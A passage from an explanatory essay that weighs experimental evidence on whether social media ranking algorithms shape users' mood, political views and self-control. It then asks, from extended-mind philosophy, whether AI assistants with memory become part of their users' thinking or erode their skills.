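In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses *W* with every post.

In an invented example, *W* is 1, *v* is 1.4 and *q* is 0.8. If the posts aren't moreish (*p* = 0), the user sees five posts on average and gains 2. If *p* rises to 0.5, they see six and gain 1. When *p* is two-thirds, they see seven and gain nothing. If *p* rises further, the reflective self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so engagement drops from seven posts to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

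Suppose the company instead makes the posts stay interesting for longer, by raising *q* from 0.8 to five-sixths and leaving *p* at zero. The user again sees six posts, but gains 2.4. A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish this improvement from the change that cut the user's gain to 1.

The model is theoretical and makes some generous assumptions, including that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones and that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. It also doesn't imply that engagement is always a bad guide. Posts that are harder to stop reading may also be better, and up to a point the user can gain from both changes at once.

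The model makes sense of Altman's trouble resisting the algorithms, because it places the conflict inside the user. But the feed remains outside the user, just as a host who knows a guest's weakness for chips is still not part of the guest.

### Part of the mind, hostile scaffolding or parasite

Altman's account best fits the view that a feed is a badly aligned part of the mind, like a craving. If it is, users should treat its selections much as they treat whatever comes to mind, and trouble with the feed should feel like trouble with oneself. This would count as merger. *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* (Parsons, 2024) quotes a demanding version of the test, which requires the person to perceive the algorithm as "a bona fide extension" of their mind. Altman seems to fail it, because he writes of "what the algorithms want me to do", as one would of somebody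 else. Never having noticed the ranking wouldn't be enough to pass, because a user can fail to notice an influence without experiencing it as their own.

Musk has also described the relationship the other way round, with the user as part of the machine. He called social networks "giant cybernetic collectives", with users plugged in like "leaves on a big tree". But he says the same of any company, and people don't usually think that employees have merged with their office equipment.

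Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* offers a way to describe a feed without treating it as part of the user. They define scaffolding as any external structure that changes the mental demands of a task. It is benign if it serves the interests of the person doing the task, and hostile if it undermines those interests and serves someone else's. Their main example of hostile scaffolding is the electronic gambling machine. They argue that people can be exploited this way because they readily rely on outside structure, which is also why they can benefit from calendars and slide rules.

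If this description is right, the harm will vary with the task, and somebody will gain from it. The same feed could be benign for keeping up with friends and hostile for getting to bed by eleven. A feed that wasted people's time through bad design, to nobody's advantage, would not be hostile. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would not be hostile either, because its only interest is its users' welfare, whereas a company that sells advertising has a separate interest of its own.

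Timms and Spurrett report that Sterelny doubts hostile scaffolding is a serious problem. He argues that sharing resources keeps them reliable, and that exploiting others through scaffolding would rarely be worth the effort. Both points apply better to a road sign than to a feed. Thousands of people see the same sign and would complain if it were wrong, whereas each user gets a different feed and can't easily compare it with others. And once a company has built the ranking system, applying it to one more person takes little effort.

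Hostile scaffolding neither amounts to merger nor rules it out, and Timms and Spurrett say they are not concerned with "the boundaries of minds". They call scaffolding "deep" when it does significant computing outside the head, as a feed does, and they treat deep scaffolding as a way for thinking to extend beyond the brain. Sterelny considers extended minds limiting cases of scaffolding. On his view, a feed could in principle become part of a mind, but its hostility would not be evidence that it had.

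The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compare smartphones to parasites. A parasite benefits from a close relationship with another species while harming its host. Their example in ScienceAlert is the head louse, which feeds on blood and causes itching. They don't think phones are always like this. ANU's *Smartphones*, a statement from Brown's university about their 2025 paper, says the comparison holds "at least some of the time". According to Downes (2025), the paper describes phones as "symbiotic partners" that partly reflect the goals of the companies behind them and can bring both benefits and harms.

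The parasite account predicts an arms race, in which users find defences and companies find ways round them. Brown and Brooks argue in *The six-legged smart phone* that individuals will lose this race because companies know so much more than they do. One would therefore expect willpower to help less than it would against a simple bad habit. Brown and Brooks favour collective measures, such as Australia's ban on social media for children and limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

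A louse lives on its host without becoming part of it, so parasitism isn't merger. Phoenix's mitochondrion reproduces only along with its host, so their interests are largely the same. X, however, can do well while a particular user does badly.

The comparison is less exact about who benefits, because a louse feeds itself, while the profit from a phone owner's attention goes to companies rather than to the phone. Timms and Spurrett's account allows for this, since it distinguishes the structure from the people it serves. It also applies to one task at a time, so it can describe something that is useful at some times and harmful at others. Hostile scaffolding is therefore the most accurate of the three descriptions of feeds, at least for those that harm their users, though only experiments on people can establish whether a feed does.

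### Filtering what nobody could read

These complaints must be weighed against how much a feed does for its users. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a typical request and shows 35. Nobody could read them all, and showing the newest first would favour whoever posted most often. X's formula cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5 per cent and the third to 43.75 per cent. It also marks down posts that the user is likely to dislike, and separate rules remove spam. For someone who opens the app to see what their friends are doing, this is benign scaffolding by Timms and Spurrett's definition.

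This is a good reply to the claim that feeds only exploit people, but a weaker defence of ranking by engagement, because the need to leave out most posts doesn't settle which ones to keep. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents an alternative, MySky, which lets people on the social network Bluesky inspect and change their own feeds. Its users still don't write or approve the posts in advance, but they can approve the rule that selects them. Someone who set such a rule and relied on it for years would have a much better claim than X's users to call the feed part of their own thinking, because it would serve a goal they had chosen and could revise.

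## What experiments on feeds have found about mood, opinion and self-control

The claim that feeds control people means that feeds determine how people feel, what they think and how much time they spend scrolling. Researchers can test each part separately, but surveys are a poor way to do it because unhappy or partisan people may scroll more to begin with. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tried the usual non-experimental methods on data from their own experiment and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

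Better evidence comes from experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users, or pay some of them to leave. Researchers report many of the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile. That could matter a good deal if it happened to millions of people, but an effect that small doesn't "determine" a person's mood, opinions or self-control in the normal sense of the word.

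### Switching the ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. But their main political attitudes did not change significantly, and neither did their polarisation, which includes how extreme their opinions are and how much they dislike the other party.

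Critics question whether the chronological feed was compared with Facebook's usual algorithm. Around the start of November 2020, partway through the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to Facebook's ranking so that fewer people would see untrustworthy election news. Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors estimate that the changed algorithm cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, according to University College Dublin, and say that Facebook returned to its earlier ranking in March 2021. They complain that Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

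So for much of the experiment, the comparison group's feed contained unusually little misinformation. That is a serious objection to citing the study as proof that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It is a weaker objection to the finding about attitudes, but it does narrow that finding. Removing an algorithm that Meta had just adjusted to limit misinformation made no detectable difference to people's opinions, but removing the ordinary algorithm might have changed them.

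In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendations lead people to more and more extreme videos. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in four experiments with 8,883 people, using a copy of YouTube that they had built.

In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but adjusted the mix, so that for some people three of the four were on the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others the list was evenly split. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

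The one-sided lists changed what people watched. Among liberals, the liberal share of the videos they chose rose by 6 percentage points, and among conservatives it fell by 12. Someone who picked at random would have shifted by about 12 points just because the list had changed. Opinions barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the one-sided lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and one group of moderates 0.05 more conservative. Both results came from the same experiment, and the other comparisons found no significant change. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos grew more extreme or stayed the same.

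The test could detect persuasion by the videos themselves. Moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, at least when the later recommendations were one-sided. But 23 minutes is a short time, and the recommendations did not adapt to each person's viewing history, though that adaptation is much of what people worry about. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

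### Switching it on

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were already using it. On X, researchers could also test the effect of switching it on for people who weren't, because in 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. About three-quarters had been using the algorithm before the experiment.

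People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm gave more conservative answers about policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

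Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because people still follow the accounts. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, Guess and colleagues would have found no effect even though the algorithm had had an effect earlier.

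This explanation is attractive, but another is possible because the two groups differed from the start. The chronological feed was not the default, so its users had chosen it deliberately and may react differently to losing it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but not for personality, which they accept might account for part of the difference. The group that switched to the algorithm and its comparison group together had only about 1,200 people.

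If the explanation is right, the experiment is the best evidence so far for the second part of the control claim, because a real company's ranking changed people's opinions and the change outlasted the ranking. The result also resembles the lasting changes of taste in Krueger's and Carroll's simulations, though the experiment gives no evidence that X trained its system to produce such changes. But the effect depended on users choosing to follow the activists the algorithm showed them. It also depended on their politics, since Democrats' views hardly changed even though the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent.

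### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm running but changed how much hostile political content participants saw. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each batch of posts to a language model, which looked for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. One experiment moved political posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed, and the other inserted extra ones. Neither experiment removed posts. Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that doing so might have raised concerns about censorship.

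In the summer of 2024, during another presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the experiments. After three days of normal use and a week of altered feeds, they rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were 2.1 points higher among people who saw fewer hostile posts than in their comparison group, and 2.5 points lower among people who saw more. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06, and −4.79 to −0.17). About three-quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

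Piccardi and colleagues point out that two degrees out of a hundred equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison is a fair way to show that the effect isn't trivial, but it could mislead, because nobody knows whether the change would have lasted another week. The experiment shows what a ranking system could do if somebody designed it to promote or bury hostility. Both experiments started from X's own choice of posts, so they didn't test the effect of that choice.

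### Why the results differ

| | Platform and period | What changed | Dislike of the other party | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off for three months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 2021–24 | One-sided recommendations for about 23 minutes | No consistent change | 0.03 to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale in two groups, otherwise none |
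| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking on for seven weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking off for seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down for a week | About 2 degrees out of 100 | Not reported |

The clearest effects come from X, and the simplest explanation is that X contains far more politics. Reordering a feed with little political content is unlikely to change anyone's political views. About 6 per cent of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political, according to a figure that Allcott and colleagues cite. On X, about half of the posts were political in Gauthier's experiment and about a third in Piccardi's, though Piccardi and colleagues had screened out people who saw hardly any political posts.

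The results also depend on when each experiment was run, because platforms keep changing. They can't show what the same platform's feed does now. Meta had emergency measures in place in late 2020, YouTube had altered its recommendations in 2019, and Gauthier's experiment took place after Musk had bought Twitter. Another study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts before Musk owned it, so he may not have caused the lean in X's algorithm.

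Direction seems to matter for the reason that Gauthier and colleagues give. How much of the feed researchers change also matters. Switching to a chronological feed brings fewer popular posts, more news and more untrustworthy sources at once, and the effects of some of these changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts and found an effect on people's dislike of the other party, which the experiments that changed whole feeds did not find.

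### How feeds affect mood

Altman wrote that feeds "determine how we feel", and Piccardi and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence on this. Their extension occasionally placed a short survey in the feed. People who were seeing fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, and their sadness about 4 points lower. People who were seeing more rated both higher by similar amounts. Ratings of calm and excitement did not change. When the researchers asked about the week as a whole, the differences were no longer significant, so the experiment is evidence that a feed can affect people's anger and sadness while they are looking at it, but not that the effect lasts.

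X's real algorithm had no significant effect on well-being in Gauthier's experiment, whether people switched to it or away from it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking chose for each user with those the same user would have seen in chronological order. The ranking picked more posts that were angry and hostile to political opponents, and users said these made them feel worse about the other side. Users also didn't prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them. This looks like the potato chips in Kleinberg's model, where people keep consuming something they wouldn't have asked for. Piccardi and colleagues' data fit this less well. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts in general got more than the rest.

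The biggest experiment on mood took people off Facebook or Instagram altogether. Just before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off for six weeks, and paid the rest to stay off for only the first week. Everyone then reported how often in the past month they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

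Leaving Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the large number of outcomes they tested. Averaged over the two platforms, the improvement is equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook effect is a little over a fifth of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more impressive given that the participants weren't patients and were paid to take part.

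Some groups may have benefited more than others. Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, though Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. Leaving Facebook improved mood more among people over 35 than among younger people.

This experiment compared Facebook and Instagram with whatever else was on people's phones, which for many included another feed. People who gave up Instagram spent about 20 minutes a day less on it but spent all of that time on other apps, so their total phone use did not fall. Those who gave up Facebook spent only about 9 minutes a day less on apps overall. The results also don't isolate the effect of ranking, because deactivation removed friends' posts, groups and event invitations as well. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited to take part completed the study.

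Smaller experiments have mostly found the same. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports that people who stay on the site have lower well-being than those who leave but know more about politics, perhaps because they get news from their feeds.

### How much time is out of people's control

Ranking keeps people scrolling, but not in every case. Guess's participants used Facebook and Instagram much less without ranking, though Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that those who lost the ranked feed on Facebook used Instagram more. On X, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. On Liu's copy of YouTube, one-sided recommendations kept one group of moderates watching 7 minutes longer on average, while another group, who had started with a conservative video they may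 not have wanted, left 5 minutes sooner.

To show a loss of self-control, researchers need evidence that people spend more time on a feed than they want to. As in Kleinberg's model, longer visits alone don't show this.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for self-control problems in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a while and gave some an app that let them limit their own future use. Those who had been paid continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Those who could set limits did so, and their screen time fell. Someone without a self-control problem would have no reason to set limits, because they could stop whenever they wanted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems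 cause 31 per cent of social media use.

That figure is probably the best support for Altman's remark about having a hard time resisting. But it comes from a model as well as from measured behaviour, and the apps it covers include web browsers and YouTube, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of ranking. It also implies that people with perfect self-control would still choose more than two-thirds of their current use.

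*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found a similar lasting effect in an earlier experiment. People paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it less when they were free to go back.

The six-week experiment of 2020 also gives some indication of how hard it is for people to leave a platform. On a typical day, about 90 per cent of the participants had been using the platform, but this dropped to between 15 and 20 per cent among those whom the researchers were paying to stay away. They could have logged back in at any time by giving up the $150. An app that people will leave for $25 a week doesn't seem to control them. But the result doesn't rule out addiction in some people, because anyone who wanted more money than that never entered the experiment, and small payments also help some people stay off drugs.

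Some people stay on a platform because their peers are there and they would miss out by leaving alone, which has little to do with ranking or willpower. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a few weeks. Most wanted a substantial payment to leave alone, but many would have paid to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave together.

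This is a trap that Altman's account doesn't cover, because each student is making a sensible choice given what the others are doing, rather than giving in to an algorithm. A student with perfect self-control or a chronological feed would be stuck too.

### Addictive design in court

American courts began to rule on these matters in 2026. On 25 March, one day after a verdict in New Mexico, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, which held the companies liable for damaging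 her health by designing their services to be addictive.

In August, a judge in New Mexico found that Meta had created a public nuisance in the state and ordered it to pay $567 million into a mental health fund for teenagers and to introduce safety measures for young users (CNA, *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). Days later, a federal appeals court let more than 3,000 lawsuits against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat go ahead, without finding that any feed is addictive. The court rejected the companies' defence that they were shielded by Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post (Mion, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits over child social media*, 2026).

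A $6 million verdict can be consistent with an effect on mood of 0.04 standard deviations. The jury had to decide whether two companies harmed one person, whereas an experiment estimates an average over thousands of people, which can be tiny even if a few are severely harmed. The courts were also dealing mainly with children. Allcott and Piccardi recruited only adults, so their experiments don't directly measure effects on a ten-year-old on YouTube. Their closest result is the one for women under 25 on Instagram, which is also the largest effect on mood in Allcott's experiment.

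Still, a finding of addictive design doesn't establish Altman's claim that "our phones control us". A company can be liable for making a product too hard to put down, as tobacco companies were, without having taken over anyone's decisions.

### Small effects and slow ones

Hudson's word "influence" fits the evidence better than "determine", which is too strong for all three parts of the claim. Changing a feed moved opinions by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and often had no detectable effect. It moved momentary anger by 5 points in a hundred and general well-being by even less. "Control" is most nearly accurate for time, but even there perhaps only a third of use is more than people would choose for themselves.

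These experiments all measure what happens to an individual over a few weeks or months while everyone else carries on as before, so they could miss large effects in several ways.

The most obvious effect that short experiments could miss is one that accumulates slowly. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* notes that in Meta's 2020 experiments, changing the feed for a month and a half had an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while dislike between the parties has grown by 1.1 standard deviations across the country. If an effect of 0.03 repeated every month and a half and never faded, it would add up to 1.1 in less than five years. There is no evidence that the effect repeats or lasts in this way, and the Integrity Institute has other reasons for doubting that social media played a large part. The experiments were too small and too short to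 settle how much feeds contributed.

Another problem is that people influence one another. Someone who leaves Facebook still talks to friends who are on it, reads newspapers whose editors watch what spreads there, and votes for politicians who write with the feed in mind. If feeds have made public life angrier, that affects both those who leave and those who stay, so comparing them won't reveal it. Liu and colleagues make a related point about their YouTube experiment, which kept the stock of videos fixed, whereas in real life people make the kinds of videos that get recommended.

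A few researchers have studied whole communities. Facebook reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, cited by Allcott and colleagues, used these differences in timing and found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived. Since everyone at a college got access at about the same time, their estimate includes the effects that students had on one another. The finding is worrying evidence about social media, but not about ranking, because Facebook had no news feed at the time.

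## AI assistants: a tool that answers, remembers and persuades

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer to whatever the user types, whereas a feed only selects from existing posts. Many assistants also store what the user tells them and use it months later, and some can send emails, book trains or edit files for the user. AI assistants have spread quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 39.4 per cent of American adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release.

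Otto's notebook gave back only what he had put into it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that the trust and glue conditions assume a passive tool like this. The less a user notices a passive tool, the more directly it is responding to what they want. That stops being true once the tool acts on its own predictions. In their example, a player may feel completely absorbed in the game while a smart racket alters strokes that seem to be the player's own.

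Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo leave open the possibility that AI can be part of the mind. They propose a category between intended and extended thinking, which they call "midtended", for work that a person and a machine generate together. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is "too..." and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. If an AI made the same suggestion, they would count it as part of the speaker's own creative process.

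The example works because the speaker already had an opinion about Deleuze and could recognise the word that fitted it. Someone who has never read Deleuze and asks a chatbot what to think of him has nothing to compare the answer with. So the same software might contribute to one person's thinking and replace another's.

An assistant that acts for its user is even less like a notebook. If someone asks it to book the cheapest train to Leeds, they supply the goal and the software does the rest. This fits Musk's picture of people as the "source of will", but so does asking a secretary to book the train.

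### A chatbot with a memory

Suppose a novelist has used the same assistant every day for a year and has told it about her nut allergy, her sister's wedding and the plot of her book. Whether the assistant meets the trust and glue conditions depends on whether we mean these stored facts or the answers it composes.

Like notes on a phone, the stored facts meet the conditions fairly well. She can get at them in seconds from any device, she believes them, and they meet the disputed condition of past endorsement because she supplied them herself. But an assistant may store its own summary of what she said, and it writes each reply afresh from that summary and what the model learned in training. A reply can therefore introduce new mistakes, whereas Otto's notebook contains only the mistakes already written in it. If a reply gives the wedding date as 12 June, she can't tell from the reply whether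 she supplied that date or the model guessed it.

Whether the assistant is reliably available depends on the company that runs it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash. It also describes how platforms removed companion chatbots in response to new Chinese rules, cutting millions of people off from their past interactions. Otto could lose his notebook too, so the risk of loss doesn't disqualify an assistant as part of the mind. But an assistant also brings a new risk that its answers will change even if the stored facts survive. If the novelist relied on the old model's judgement about her plot, a backup of their conversations won't restore that judgement.

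The answers that assistants compose fit the condition of automatic belief less easily. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In the early conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38 per cent, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

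Unlike Otto, who acts on his notebook every time, these participants rejected the assistant's advice about half the time. They weren't believing it automatically, but they couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one. The researchers had chosen questions that people found hard, so someone asking about their own job might do better, though people often turn to an assistant because they don't know the answer.

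### Clark on AI, and a chatbot made from his books

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. He also thinks people need new habits for judging what to rely on. The paper applies the argument of *Natural-Born Cyborgs* to chatbots and, like the book, counts against Altman's claim that the merge began recently.

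The advice about new habits is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with Clark's own conditions, since a person who has to judge each answer isn't believing it automatically. As with web search, the judging could become automatic with practice, but this is harder with assistants because their false answers may read just like their true ones, while a searcher can learn to distrust certain websites. Margondai and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which language models mostly gave confidence ratings of 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not their answers were right. In Jones's experiments, people learned whom to trust only when somebody told them the correct answers, and users of assistants seldom have anyone to do that.

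Clark has also helped to build a chatbot. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about the extended mind using Clark's writings. They could have adjusted the model's internal settings by training it further on his work, a method called fine-tuning. Instead they used retrieval-augmented generation, which works roughly like this:

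1. The developers put the writings in a searchable store outside the model.
2. When somebody asks a question, the system searches the store for relevant passages.
3. It gives these passages to the model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer that draws on them.

The model is now in something like Otto's position, with the store as its notebook. *ChatGPT, extended* asks whether Digital Andy is itself an extended cognitive or computational system. It finds that philosophers of the extended mind and engineers of language models have been converging on similar ideas.

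That comparison helps explain the engineering, but it also shows a limit of the trust and glue conditions. Digital Andy can always reach its store, does so easily and needn't check what it finds there. Hardly anyone would infer from this that it has beliefs about the mind. The conditions are for deciding whether a resource has become part of an existing mind, and can't establish that such a mind exists.

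Digital Andy doesn't obviously extend Clark's own mind either. Clark endorsed the passages in its store when he wrote them, so they are rather like entries in Otto's notebook. But he hasn't endorsed the answers the model composes from them, and might disagree with them.

### Consulted or extended

Margondai and colleagues argue that a language model fails the test for being part of a mind precisely when people use it well, because it is then "consulted, not extended". Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but people should check a language model because it makes mistakes and is poor at signalling them. Margondai and colleagues call automatic endorsement "the dominant failure mode of human-AI teams".

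In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy also fell.

But the same review also describes people trusting AI too little. In a study by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had it would have done better to trust it more. Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, most of them from before today's language models. People working with an AI did better than people alone (an effect of 0.64 standard deviations)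 but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The loss was larger when the AI was better than the person, because people could then do harm by overruling it. Automatic belief is therefore one serious way for such teams to fail, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the main one.

Another problem with using this argument against the extension claim is that it concerns how people should use a model, while the conditions concern how they do use it. A reckless user who believes every answer would meet conditions that a careful user does not. The trust dilemma from web search applies here too, because the people with the best claim to have merged with their assistants are those who use them least carefully.

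One response is to drop the requirement of automatic belief. Margondai and colleagues prefer the "AI extender" account to Clark and Chalmers's because, as they read it, an extender needn't be something its user believes automatically. The term comes from *AI Extenders* (2019), in which Hernández-Orallo and Vold object to the usual picture of people and AI as separate systems whose goals need aligning, because much AI is in tools that people think with. Their later chapter, *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, describes extenders as "tightly coupled" to their users and equipped with machine learning or similar techniques. It places extenders on a continuum, so a tool can be more or less a part of somebody's thinking.

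This includes the careful user again, but it also includes much else. A patient may constantly consult a trusted doctor and weigh everything the doctor says, but that doesn't make the doctor part of the patient. Without automatic belief, an extender has to differ from an adviser by being "tightly coupled" to the user, and Adams and Aizawa said that closeness of that kind could never make one thing part of another. The idea of an extender is more useful for identifying risks, which Margondai and colleagues list as dependency, manipulation through the tool, and decline of the ability the tool extends.

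### What people can do without the assistant

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. People have long used such aids to store information and do arithmetic, but an AI assistant can also take over reasoning and writing.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how a general-purpose chatbot affected students' work in school mathematics. The students did better while they could use it and worse once the researchers took it away. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that randomised trials have found this pattern among students, and suggests that the students had used the tool to skip the thinking that builds the skill. A later study it describes found that students who discussed the material with the AI and asked for explanations learned more than those who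 asked for answers.

This second finding matters more for the extension claim than the first. Taking away Otto's notebook deprives him of something he had written down and used, but the students who asked for answers had never learned the method. It is more natural to say that the chatbot solved the problems for them, though a defender can still say that student and chatbot together knew the mathematics. Working within the theory of extended cognition, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) similarly warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that AI is likely to substitute for students' mental activity.

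Skilled professionals may lose abilities they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after their clinics began to use AI to help find adenomas. These growths can turn into cancer, and missing them can be fatal. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations done without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent, a fall of about a fifth.

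The study was observational, however, and Margondai and colleagues summarise other doctors' published objections to it. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, so it isn't clear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

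The study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is better known but weaker. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help. The more outside help people had, the less connected the activity across their brains. Language model users felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83 per cent of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished.

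The participants were split into three groups, so that percentage describes only about 18 people. A 2026 critique by Kohrs and colleagues documents problems with the analysis and reporting. Even if the brain results are right, they don't show damage, because brain activity should fall when a tool does some of the work. The lack of ownership is more interesting, because one might expect the writers to regard the essay as theirs if the model had been working as part of their minds.

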